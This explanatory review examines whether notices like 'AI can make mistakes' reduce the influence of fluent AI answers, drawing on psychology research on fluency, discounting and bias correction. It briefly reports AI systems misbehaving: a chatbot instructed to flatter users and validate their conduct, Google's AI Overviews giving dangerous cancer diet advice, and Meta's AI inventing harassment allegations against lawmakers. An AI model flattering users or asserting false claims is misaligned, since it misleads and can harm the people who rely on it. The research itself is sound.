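# Can warnings about unreliability undo the influence of fluent AI outputs on human judgement?

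## What would it mean for a warning to undo an influence?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in fluent prose. Fluency is the ease with which a person reads, understands or recalls something, and the feeling of that ease. A wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Researchers call a plausible but false output a hallucination. ChatGPT still produces them, even after OpenAI brought GPT-6 to all its users in October 2026, according to Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*. The usual safeguard for readers is a short notice that the system can make mistakes. Psychologists have long studied the underlying question of whether people can give a message or a feeling less weight once they learn that it deserves less. In 2025 and 2026 researchers ran experiments on warnings about AI text, video and conversation, and their results conflict.

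The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Doctors normally recommend the reverse, and specialists warned that patients who followed the summary could be more likely to die from the disease, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* noted that Google disputes the investigation and says many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots.

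A patient might read such a summary with the warning "AI can make mistakes" underneath, notice the warning and agree with it, and still buy low-fat food the following week. Her opinion of the AI may have dropped a little, but the summary still shapes what she eats. To undo the summary's influence, the warning would have to return her judgement to what it would have been if she had never read the summary.

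### Warnings, labels and corrections

A warning is a statement that an output or its source may be wrong, biased or meant to persuade, without identifying a specific problem. An AI label is a statement that a machine produced the content, whether or not the content is reliable. A correction is a statement that a particular claim is false or misleading, usually with the reason. For the patient, "AI-generated" would be a label, "AI can make mistakes" a warning, and "people with pancreatic cancer should not avoid high-fat foods" a correction. Someone has to find an error before it can be corrected, but a company can put a warning under every answer without knowing which ones are wrong. This probably explains why warnings are so common.

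Warnings in current products are brief. Gemini's standing footnote reads "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false AI answers, quotes the standard ChatGPT notice as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In 2023 that notice was slightly more specific and mentioned inaccurate information "about people, places, or facts". The programmer Simon Willison called even that a massive understatement, because ChatGPT would also invent new details to defend a false claim. Google put a small "Check important info" under AI Overviews in 2025 and was testing a larger version by November, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025). Fuller advice appears on help pages,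 away from the answers. Anthropic admits in *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* that Claude can write things that "might look correct but are very mistaken".

Gemini's footnote combines a warning with an instruction to check, and the two could work differently. A reader who follows the instruction may find and correct the error, while one who only takes in the warning has to decide how much to discount an answer that still looks fine. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 and found that respondents disliked general warnings and responded better to guidance on checking. (Three of the five researchers work at Google, which displays both.) 70% of respondents already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so most readers learn nothing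 new from the standard notice.

Most of the legal duties concern labels, and a chatbot could satisfy the disclosure rules in New York, California and the European Union without telling users that its answers may be wrong. New York requires operators of companion chatbots, which aim to keep users socially engaged, to remind users that they are not interacting with a human. The reminder must appear at least once a day and in chats of more than three hours, according to a summary by the New York State Senate. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is fairly similar, with some differences on notifications and minors, as JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to inform users and to make AI-generated content identifiable, according to Blanchard and colleagues' summary. Under the Act as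 adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026.

New York nearly went further. Its legislature passed bill A 3411 on 9 March 2026 (Troutman Pepper Locke, *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, 2026). The bill would have required every generative AI system to display a conspicuous notice that its outputs may be inaccurate, with penalties of up to $1,000 for each user not shown the notice (Mondaq, *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI fabricated sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the sponsors. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, saying it would also have covered artistic content not meant as fact (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026).

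In Italy, the difference between a label and a warning determined what AI companies had to change. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial intelligence antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure*, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown Italian users only a generic phrase that began "AI-generated, for reference". Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM, did not accept this as notice of the risk of hallucinations. In April 2026 it announced commitments from companies including DeepSeek and NOVA AI, which now display permanent warnings about hallucinations, in Italian, below their chat windows (AGCM, 2026).

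### The three moments

Warnings are one kind of discounting cue, which is any information that gives a person reason to put less weight on a message or a feeling. A cue that reaches the patient before she reads the summary is a forewarning. One that reaches her after she reads it is an after-warning, whether it comes before or after she decides what to eat.

What she can do with a warning depends on when it comes. If it comes before she reads, she can question the claims as she meets them. If it comes after she reads, she can only reweigh what she has already taken in. If it comes after she decides, she must also give up a conclusion, and perhaps change a week's shopping based on it.

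Real products don't separate these moments clearly. A permanent footnote is always on the screen, so the timing depends on when the reader notices it, and someone who sees the same line under every answer may stop noticing it. With AI Overviews, the warning could come very late. "Google makes people click through before they find any disclaimer," said Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, in the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Experimenters can control when people see a warning, so their results may not carry over to a footnote.

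### Measuring what remains

Nobody can observe what one patient would have believed had she not searched, but researchers can estimate it for groups. Suppose they randomly assign volunteers to three groups and ask them to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agree that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. One group gives its rating without seeing any AI output, another reads an AI output first, and the third reads the same output with a warning before rating. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so apart from chance, differences between their mean ratings come from what they read.

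Residual influence is the share of the output's effect that remains after the warning:

residual influence = (warned mean − no-output mean) ÷ (unwarned mean − no-output mean)

Suppose the mean judgement is 4.0 without the output, 6.0 with it, and 5.5 with the output and a warning. The output moved unwarned readers by 2.0 points and warned readers by 1.5. Residual influence is 1.5 ÷ 2.0, or 75%, so the warning removed a quarter of the effect. A warned mean of 4.0 would give 0%, meaning the warning had completely undone the influence. A warned mean of 3.6 would give −20%, which is overcorrection, because readers have adjusted so far against the output that they err in the opposite direction. A value above 100% would mean the warning had strengthened the output's influence.

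An average of 75% can arise in more than one way. Every warned reader might lower their rating by half a point, from 6.0 to 5.5. Alternatively, a quarter of them might dismiss the output entirely and return to 4.0 while the rest stay at 6.0, which also gives a mean of 5.5. Someone trying to improve the notice would want to know which had happened.

Many experiments leave out the no-output group and compare only warned with unwarned readers. They can show that a warning lowered ratings by half a point. They cannot show whether half a point is most of the influence or a sliver of it, as the same two means (6.0 unwarned, 5.5 warned) make clear when the missing baseline varies:

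| Mean without the output | Effect of the output | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 87.5% |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 75% |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 5.75 | 0.25 | −100% |

The bottom row also shows a weakness of the measure. When an output barely affects people's judgements, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a small sampling error can change the percentage a lot. Residual influence is only worth computing where the output had a clear effect to begin with.

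Readers in the unwarned group already have doubts about AI, as the survey by Kelley and colleagues suggests, so the design measures what a notice adds to those doubts.

### Trust, influence and discernment

Trust in a system is an opinion about the source, whereas influence is the change in the judgement itself, here the imagined patient's judgement about food. If someone had asked her whether she trusted AI summaries, her answer might have made the notice look like a success even if the summary still influenced her judgement. Blanchard and colleagues similarly distinguish scepticism, verification (whether a person checks) and reliance (whether the answer affects the decision), and point out that a person can doubt an answer and still rely on it. They describe one experiment in which an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the effect of particular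 pieces of AI misinformation.

Asking people how much a warning influenced them is not enough to establish whether it did. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short advisory texts, some with a disclaimer, and asked how strongly the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The average answer on a five-point scale was 3.23 to 3.40 with a disclaimer, depending on its placement, and 3.12 without one. The study is small and exploratory, but people reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, so their answers do not measure the disclaimer's influence.

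Discernment is the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Suppose that without a warning, readers accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If a warning lowers these figures to 60% and 40%, readers accept fewer errors but also reject more good answers, so their discernment hasn't improved. It has improved if the figures become 80% and 40%. Signal detection theory makes this distinction exact. An experiment that uses only wrong answers, like the hypothetical one about diet, would show the same benefit in both cases, because any loss of influence looks like a gain. A warning also shouldn't completely undo the influence of a right answer, and how much readers should discount an answer depends on how often the system errs.

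### Reading a null result

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both trust and influence. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with users even when the users are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that was instructed to treat the user's conduct as justified. About a quarter of the participants saw no banner above the chat. The others saw one of three banners: an AI label ("This chatbot is AI, not human"), a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

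Both warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance, by 0.11. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread; psychologists call a difference in these units Cohen's d.) The team found no statistically significant change in how right participants thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

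A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but also with effects of other sizes. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of plausible effects. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true effect. To claim that a warning does not work, researchers must name the smallest effect that would matter and show that the interval excludes effects of that size. Ibrahim and colleagues set this threshold at 0.15 in advance. Their estimates are below, with signs arranged so that a positive number means the banner reduced the chatbot's influence.

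| Banner | Less sure of being in the right | More willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Warning | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Warning with harms | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

On willingness to repair, the intervals for the AI label and the longer warning end below 0.15, so by the team's own rule neither banner had a meaningful effect. The AI label's interval for being in the right ends at 0.15 after rounding, so it is unclear whether it meets the same rule. The other three intervals extend past 0.15 and therefore don't rule out a meaningful effect. The abstract's wording, that the warning "does not reliably reduce" the influence, is about right, but the statement in the results that no label reduced susceptibility goes beyond what the intervals support. The contrast with trust is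 also less sharp than the title suggests. Performance trust fell by 0.11 and the sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference.

Whether 0.15 is a small effect depends on how far the chatbot had moved people, which this experiment could not measure because every participant talked to the sycophantic version. A warning that reduced the shift in judgements by 0.15 would remove a quarter of the influence if the conversation had shifted them by 0.60, but half if it had shifted them by 0.30. Narrower intervals would help, but halving their width would take about four times as many participants, or roughly 2,600 in each group instead of about 650.

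## Can people discount ease of reading or recall once they know where it comes from?

An AI answer can influence a reader through what it claims and through how easily it reads. A warning might make the patient in the earlier example doubt the claim about fatty food, or it might make her distrust the impression left by the clear sentences. The measure of residual influence combines both effects. Psychologists have studied the feeling of ease separately. Typically they create a feeling of ease or difficulty, give some people another explanation for it, and see whether those people stop relying on it.

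### How a feeling becomes evidence

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. According to Raghubir and Menon (2005), people believe that the more events of some kind they have in memory, the easier it is to recall any one of them. So when an event comes to mind easily, they conclude that there must be many like it. This is often a reasonable guess, but it goes wrong when recall is easy for another reason, such as a recent news story.

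Judgements of truth seem to work in a similar way. People are more likely to rate a claim as true if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a claim easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Ease can have this effect without repetition. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and people were more likely to judge the easy-to-read ones true.

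People can also mistake familiarity for fame. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) showed participants the names of people who were not famous. A day later, participants mistook some of these names for famous ones. They did not do this when tested straight away, presumably because they still remembered seeing the names in the experiment. After a day the names still felt familiar, but participants were less able to say why.

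Plain vocabulary, tidy formatting and similar wording from one answer to the next could make AI answers feel easy to read. The closest evidence concerns length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

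This is good evidence that a feature unrelated to accuracy can raise confidence, but length is not the same as fluency. A longer explanation takes more work to read, and readers may see it as a sign of expertise or care. A direct test would word the same claims in easier and harder ways, measure both ease and belief, and tell half the readers where the ease came from. No published experiment seems to have done this with AI text. The evidence on whether people can discount ease comes from tasks about memory, surnames and trivia.

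### Six examples or twelve

Early studies of availability could not show whether people judged by how easily examples came to mind or by how many examples they recalled, because the two usually go together. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people heard a list of 19 famous and 20 less famous names and thought the famous group was larger. They also recalled about 50% more famous names than less famous ones.

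In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1990; journal publication 1991), Schwarz, Bless and colleagues separated ease of recall from the amount recalled by setting the number of examples. They asked 40 female students at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. In pretests, most people had easily produced eight or nine examples but struggled to find more than ten. A student who listed 12 assertive acts had more evidence that she was assertive than one who listed 6, but she had also struggled to recall it.

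Students who described 6 assertive acts rated their assertiveness at 6.3 out of 10, and those who described 12 rated it at 5.2. Unassertive acts had the opposite effect, with ratings of 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. The students seemed to reason that they couldn't be very assertive if examples were so hard to find. With nine or ten students in each group, the result fell just short of statistical significance.

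A second experiment, with 158 students, repeated this pattern and added a discounting cue. The researchers told some students that most earlier participants had found the task easy, and told others that most had found it hard. A student who struggled to find 12 examples and heard that most others had too should have concluded that her difficulty was weak evidence about her character. The cue had no significant effect. Looking back, Schwarz and colleagues suggested that people judge their own character by their own feelings, whatever other people experience. They also suggested that the cue might have increased the feeling's impact by drawing attention to it. A notice about fluent AI text could conceivably increase the influence of fluency in the same way.

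The third experiment is the one later researchers cite as evidence of discounting. In it, 78 female students did the recall task while meditation music played through their headphones. The researchers told some that the music helped people recall times when they had been assertive, and the others that it helped people recall times when they had felt insecure. They never told anyone that the music made recall harder, but later accounts often simplify the design. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), for example, describe the music as distracting.

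The cue worked differently for easy and difficult recall. A student who quickly found 6 assertive examples, and who believed that the music brought back assertive memories, could credit the music with the ease. A student who struggled to find 12 assertive examples could blame the music if she believed that it brought back insecure memories. She had to work out for herself that music which helped one kind of memory might get in the way of the other. These were the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9 where higher means more assertive:

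| Examples recalled | Music could not explain the feeling | Music could explain the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 assertive | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 12 assertive | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 unassertive | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 unassertive | 4.4 | 4.0 |

When the music could not explain the feeling, the students again rated themselves according to ease of recall. When it could, the pattern reversed, and students who had recalled 12 assertive acts rated themselves as more assertive than those who had recalled 6. The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant. The students may have set the feeling aside and based their ratings on the number of examples.

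The students' ratings don't all fit the idea that they simply went by what they recalled. Those who recalled 6 assertive examples rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled 6 unassertive ones, at 3.9 against 5.1. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that these students discounted the ease of recall and then came to doubt that their examples were typical. This looks like overcorrection. People can't work out how much to subtract for a feeling just from knowing where it comes from, yet knowing the amount is one of the conditions for accurate correction that Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out in 1994. The experiment had no group that skipped the recall task, so nobody can calculate how much influence the ease of recall still had.

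The evidence is also thin. Each group had nine or ten students, and none of the reported comparisons between pairs of groups would be significant in the usual two-sided test. The students who recalled 12 examples did not report significantly more difficulty than those who recalled 6 (6.7 against 5.9 on a nine-point scale), so it is unclear how much feeling of difficulty there was to discount.

Wänke, Schwarz and Bless (1995), in *The availability heuristic revisited*, tested the missing case, in which people believed that something had made recall harder. Their 28 undergraduates gave the lowest estimates of frequency when they thought an irrelevant feature of the situation had helped them recall examples, and the highest when they thought it had hindered them. This makes sense if people treat ease as evidence, because examples that come to mind easily despite an obstacle suggest that there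 are many. However, 28 people is a very small sample for an experiment that compares several conditions.

### Discounting without being told

Unlike the students with headphones, who needed an explanation involving music, people in *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks* (Oppenheimer, 2004) discounted ease without being given an explanation for it. Oppenheimer started from the general principle that the more confident someone is in one cause of an event, the less they believe in other possible causes. The surname Nixon, for instance, comes to mind quickly for most Americans, and they know this is because of the former president rather than how common the name is.

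In Oppenheimer's first experiment, people estimated how common surnames were, and they used fame as a reason to discount how easily a name came to mind. In the second, they discounted the availability of their own surname, which is familiar to its owner however rare it is. The third used people's initials in a task about how often letters occur, and bringing another possible cause to mind was enough to make people rely less on availability. He concluded that people can discount a mental state spontaneously, even when nobody offers them another explanation for it.

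These experiments probably give the best case for thinking that readers could discount fluency in AI text. But people who hear the name Nixon already know why it is familiar, whereas the usual notice, "AI can make mistakes", doesn't explain why an answer felt so clear. Readers may already know that AI makes mistakes without connecting the smoothness of an answer to how the system works. A notice that the system writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong would be closer to Oppenheimer's cue.

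Menon and Raghubir (2003), however, report four studies in which ease of recall kept affecting judgements even after it had lost its credibility as a source of information. They argue that people experience this ease automatically and may use it simply because it is accessible. On this view, a reader could agree that smooth prose is no evidence that an answer is correct and still find the answer more convincing because of it. Yahalom and Schul (2016) give a different reason for caution about the music experiment. They found that the effect of ease depended on how people perceived the background of the situation, and argue that neither distraction nor misattribution (crediting a feeling to the wrong cause) could explain their results.

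### Whether the recall effect replicates

People can discount a feeling only if it was influencing them. If recalling 12 examples rather than 6 doesn't change how people judge themselves, the reversal in the music experiment was probably due to chance.

The published evidence for the ease-of-retrieval effect looked favourable in 2017. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 studies from 142 papers. It expressed the effect as a correlation, where 0 means that the number of examples had no relation to people's judgements and 1 means a perfect relation. In studies that followed the original design, the average was 0.25 when the judgement was closely tied to what people had recalled, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect.

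Journals tend to publish positive results, which inflates averages. Two methods of correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.19 and 0.16. The average was also lower, at 0.14, under a method that weights studies more strictly by size, mainly because of some very large unpublished studies by David Yeager and Jon Krosnick.

The same analysis supported the idea that people can discount the feeling of ease. In conditions where researchers had tried to weaken or reverse the effect, the average correlation was −0.18. Giving people another explanation for the feeling, such as the music, was among the changes that reduced and reversed the effect.

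Weingarten and Hutchinson also divided the effect into a part that passed through people's reported feeling of ease and a part that did not. In studies with the original design, each part was about 0.11. In the conditions meant to weaken the effect, the part through ease was 0.04 and the other part was −0.21. Taken at face value, these results mean that over a third of the influence of ease remained, and that the overall effect reversed because people started using something else, perhaps the number of examples.

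These figures cover many different manipulations, including changes to people's mood and how carefully they thought, so they don't measure discounting alone. The method also depends on strong assumptions about measurement error. Still, they suggest that a cue may work partly by leading people to use other information. A reader who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar illness may have very little of it, unlike a student judging her own assertiveness, who can draw on a lifetime of experience.

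Two direct attempts to repeat the original finding have failed. Yeager and colleagues (2019) reran a set of 12 experiments in a large national sample, and only the assertiveness experiment failed to replicate, according to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). That experiment had about 1,300 participants, compared with 40 in the original. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) tried again with 661 people and also found no effect on assertiveness.

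Three earlier studies by the same researchers, with between 312 and 350 people in each, also found no effect of ease of recall on how confident eyewitnesses are in identifying a suspect. In three of the four studies, the task did change how difficult people found recall, but there was no sign that they used that difficulty in their judgements.

In a Replication Index post, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that there is no credible evidence for the effect. Of the 128 published tests he collected, 83% had statistically significant results. From the distribution of the results, he estimated that only about 8% would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran. His estimate of the average effect was close to zero, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.02.

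He also criticised the 2017 analysis for giving too much weight to seven data points, each from fewer than ten participants. When he weighted the same data by sample size, the corrected effect almost disappeared. His reanalysis is a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed, and Weingarten and Hutchinson note that the kind of correction he uses tends to underestimate true effects. But the two large replications support the same conclusion without relying on his method.

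There may be exceptions. Schimmack identified a few groups of studies with stronger results, in which people judged how expensive a shop was, how much they would pay for a trip to England, or how good their memory for an event was. He suggests that people had little stable information to draw on for these judgements, whereas most people have a settled view of how assertive they are. If he is right, ease might matter more when people ask AI systems about things they don't know. But he picked out these studies after seeing their results, and he says that preregistered replications are needed.

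Availability in the broader sense has held up better. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful repeat of Tversky and Kahneman's letter experiment with about 2,900 people. Participants thought certain letters appeared more often at the start of words than in third place, and the effect was medium-sized (half a standard deviation). But Schwarz and his colleagues considered this kind of result ambiguous, because words are easier to find by their first letter and people can also find more of them. The result doesn't establish that people use the feeling of ease.

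The music experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own. The failed replications cast less doubt on Oppenheimer's results, because he used names and letters that were already familiar and did not ask people for few or many examples. However, there seems to be no large direct replication of his experiments. People plausibly discount a feeling when its real cause is obvious to them, but how much of the feeling's influence they remove is unknown.

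### Warning people about repetition

The truth effect is much better supported than the effect of recalling few or many examples. It is also closer to reading AI answers, because in both cases people judge whether claims are true.

In *Unveiling the Truth* (2017), Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg told participants about the truth effect and asked them to avoid it. In the first experiment, they also advised the warned participants to consider whether they had seen a statement before, but the warning did not significantly reduce the truth effect. In the second, they added control questions and reminders to make sure participants understood the warning. This time the warning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers found no sign that participants had overcorrected.

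This warning was much stronger than a one-line warning under a chat window. It described the bias and told people what to do about it, and it seems to have worked only when the researchers checked that people had understood it.

Madeline Jalbert, Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You Is True*, warned people that half of the claims they were about to see would be false. This also reduced the truth effect without removing it. The warning was about the reliability of the claims and did not mention repetition or ease, so it resembles an AI notice more closely. It was also more informative than most AI notices, since "half" is a specific error rate, while "can make mistakes" could mean one answer in three or one in a thousand.

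In both studies, warned participants still somewhat favoured repeated claims over new ones. The new claims provide a baseline, so this gap measures the remaining influence of repetition fairly directly.

How long such protection lasts may depend on memory. Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, describe an earlier study in which people read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. They could tell the myths from the facts almost perfectly straight afterwards, but half an hour later they remembered many of the myths as true. A common explanation is that a claim's familiarity outlasts the memory of where it came from, as with the names in the fame experiment. Kemp and her colleagues caution that a later meta-analysis attributed many such results to unreliable measures and small samples.

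Two experiments found that repeating false headlines before correcting them had mixed effects. Younger and older adults read the headlines once or three times, then saw corrections, and took a memory test one to three days later. Repetition helped people notice and remember the corrections, but it led to more errors when they had forgotten that a headline had been corrected. Warnings may have a similar weakness, because a reader who remembers a claim but has forgotten that it came from an AI system has no reason to apply the warning to it.

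### What is left when the ease is gone

People who know why a text feels easy to read, and discount that feeling, can still be persuaded by its content. Suppose the AI summary tells the patient to avoid fat and adds that the pancreas produces enzymes that digest fat. The added fact is true, and it makes the bad advice sound sensible. She could discount the smooth wording completely and still find the argument convincing. To reject the advice, she would need to know something else, for example that people with pancreatic cancer often struggle to keep their weight up and that doctors can prescribe the missing enzymes. Explanations and cited sources can also change how much people rely on an answer, for reasons that have little to do with how easy it is to read.

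In the earlier worked example, the AI output moved readers' average agreement from 4.0 to 6.0. Suppose a clumsy version with the same facts and arguments would have moved it to 5.5. Fluency then accounts for half a point of the two-point shift, and readers who discounted it perfectly would still show 75% of the original influence. If the clumsy version moved agreement only to 4.5, perfect discounting would leave 25%. Nobody seems to have measured how much of AI text's influence comes from its fluency, so we can't yet say how much a warning could achieve by acting on fluency alone.

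## Why do people correct a known bias too little or too much?

Suppose the patient in the earlier example reads the notice under the AI summary and decides to give the advice about fatty food less weight. She still has to decide how much less. In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed attempts to warn people about biasing information and found results that seemed to contradict each other. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), they report that people who became aware of an influence sometimes removed it completely, sometimes adjusted too little or too much, and sometimes did not adjust at all.

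Wilson and Brekke called the underlying problem mental contamination, an unwanted response caused by unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm. She interviews a young African-American attorney, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him, but then wonders whether his race affected her impression. She can't tell by introspection, because she doesn't know how she formed that impression.

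### Four conditions for getting it right

Wilson and Brekke argued that people can avoid a contaminated judgement only if they notice the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates these conditions. A general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" helps people meet some of them more than others.

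To detect the bias, she has to realise that the summary has changed her view. The notice is about the system's errors, so she could agree with all of it and still think her own view of fatty food is common sense. She may also forget where the idea came from. In eight experiments, *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias* (Marks and Arkes, 2010) found that people's success in disregarding information depended on whether they confused its source. According to *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000), contamination is more likely when the unwanted source resembles the one a person means to use. A summary that reads like a hospital leaflet would be hard to tell apart from a real leaflet.

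The patient wants good advice, but she will want to remove the summary's influence only if she thinks the summary might be wrong. The notice gives her a weak reason to think so, because it also appears under correct answers.

The direction of the summary's influence is fairly easy to work out in her case, because the summary recommended avoiding fat. It would be harder to work out for an answer containing twenty claims, since the notice doesn't identify the doubtful ones.

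A reader cannot tell from a warning notice how much an AI summary has influenced her. To work that out, she would need to know what she would have thought without reading the summary, which nobody can observe. To decide how much to correct, she would also need some idea of how likely the summary is to be wrong, because she should keep the influence of good advice.

Finally, she has to be able to change her response. She can easily lower a rating on a questionnaire, but to decide what to buy for dinner she needs some other view of what she should eat, and the notice doesn't contain one.

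### Adjusting by a theory of the bias

People who don't know how much something has influenced them can still guess. This is the central idea of the flexible correction model, which Richard Petty and Duane Wegener developed in the 1990s, beginning with *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty and Wegener, 1993). In this model, "correction" means adjusting one's own judgement, whether or not anyone has identified a false claim.

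Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, describe the steps. People look for possible biases and find one. They have, or make up, a theory about which way it pushed them and how far. If they are motivated and able, they then move their judgement the other way by that amount. They are removing the influence they believe in, so any error in the theory ends up in the judgement:

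remaining bias = true shift − believed shift

In the earlier worked example, the AI output moved readers from 4.0 to 6.0, so the true shift is 2 points. A reader who believes that the output moved her by 0.5 will lower her rating to 5.5, which leaves a bias of +1.5. If she believes that it moved her by 3, she will lower her rating to 3.0 and end up with a bias of −1. She has read the same output and the same warning in both cases. The model also allows for two stranger mistakes, shown in the last two rows:

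| True shift | Believed shift | Final rating | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 6.5 | +2.5 |

In the third row, the output had no effect on the reader's rating, so her correction introduced a bias. In the fourth, she believed that the output had lowered her rating when it had raised it, so her adjustment increased the bias.

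An average can hide both under-correction and over-correction. If half of the readers think the shift is 0.5 and the other half think it is 3.5, their final ratings will be 5.5 and 2.5, with a mean of 4.0. Residual influence is then 0%, as if the warning had worked perfectly, although every reader is 1.5 points out. Axt and Lai, in *Reducing Discrimination*, draw a similar distinction between bias (how far errors favour one side) and noise (how many errors people make). A warning could remove the bias and still leave a lot of noise.

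Petty and colleagues tested the model with a speech in favour of compulsory exams before graduation. Their 120 participants, all students at Ohio State University, first read an interview in which the speaker either praised them or insulted them by comparison with students at the University of Michigan, a rival. After the students read the speech, the researchers told some of them not to let their opinion of the speaker influence their answers.

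Without the instruction, students who liked the speaker were about half a unit more favourable to the exams, on a standardised scale, than those who did not (0.18 against −0.35). With the instruction, the gap slightly reversed (−0.07 against 0.23). Most of the change came from students who had read the insulting interview.

The researchers had also given some students strong arguments and others weak ones. The strong arguments were more persuasive, and the instruction did not detectably change the size of this difference. This suggests that the students adjusted for the speaker without examining the speech more closely, unsurprisingly, since they had already read it. A warning shown after an AI answer might likewise lower a reader's rating of the answer without making her better at spotting its errors.

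A second experiment tested what happens when people correct for a bias they don't have. Some of its 56 students had good reason to read closely, because the exams might begin the following year. For the others, the exams were ten years away, and they also had to hold a seven-digit number in memory. On a scale from −16 to 16, these inattentive readers favoured the exams much more when they liked the speaker than when they disliked the speaker (12.1 against 6.0), while the attentive readers hardly differed (9.0 against 8.4). When asked to set their feelings aside, both groups adjusted in much the same way, so the attentive readers ended up more favourable to the exams when they disliked the speaker, which is the mistake in the third row of the table.

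Each condition had only seven students, so this is an illustration more than a firm result. The researchers also set aside the sessions held after Michigan beat Ohio State at football, midway through the study. In those sessions, the instruction had no effect, and students reported trying less hard to ignore their feelings about the speaker. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike they consider justified. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits Wilson and Brekke's point that people correct a bias only if they want to.

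### Warnings about anchors

The most thorough early test of when and how to warn people used anchors, which are numbers that pull an estimate towards them. In the last of five studies, Wilson and colleagues asked 408 students at the University of Virginia, who knew little about the question, to estimate how many doctors the local phone book listed. All except a control group first copied an ID number of around 1,930 and judged whether the number of doctors was higher or lower than that number.

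Seven of the groups that saw a number also read a warning that numbers in people's heads can influence their later answers, and a request not to let this happen. Five of these groups were correctly told that large numbers raise estimates, one was wrongly told that they lower them, and one wasn't told the direction of the effect. Students read the warning before they saw the ID number, after copying it, after comparing it with the number of doctors, or after giving an estimate, which they could then revise.

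None of the warnings removed the effect. The control group's average estimate was 219 doctors, and every group that had seen an ID number gave a significantly higher one. Those groups did not differ significantly from each other, whatever the warning and whenever it came.

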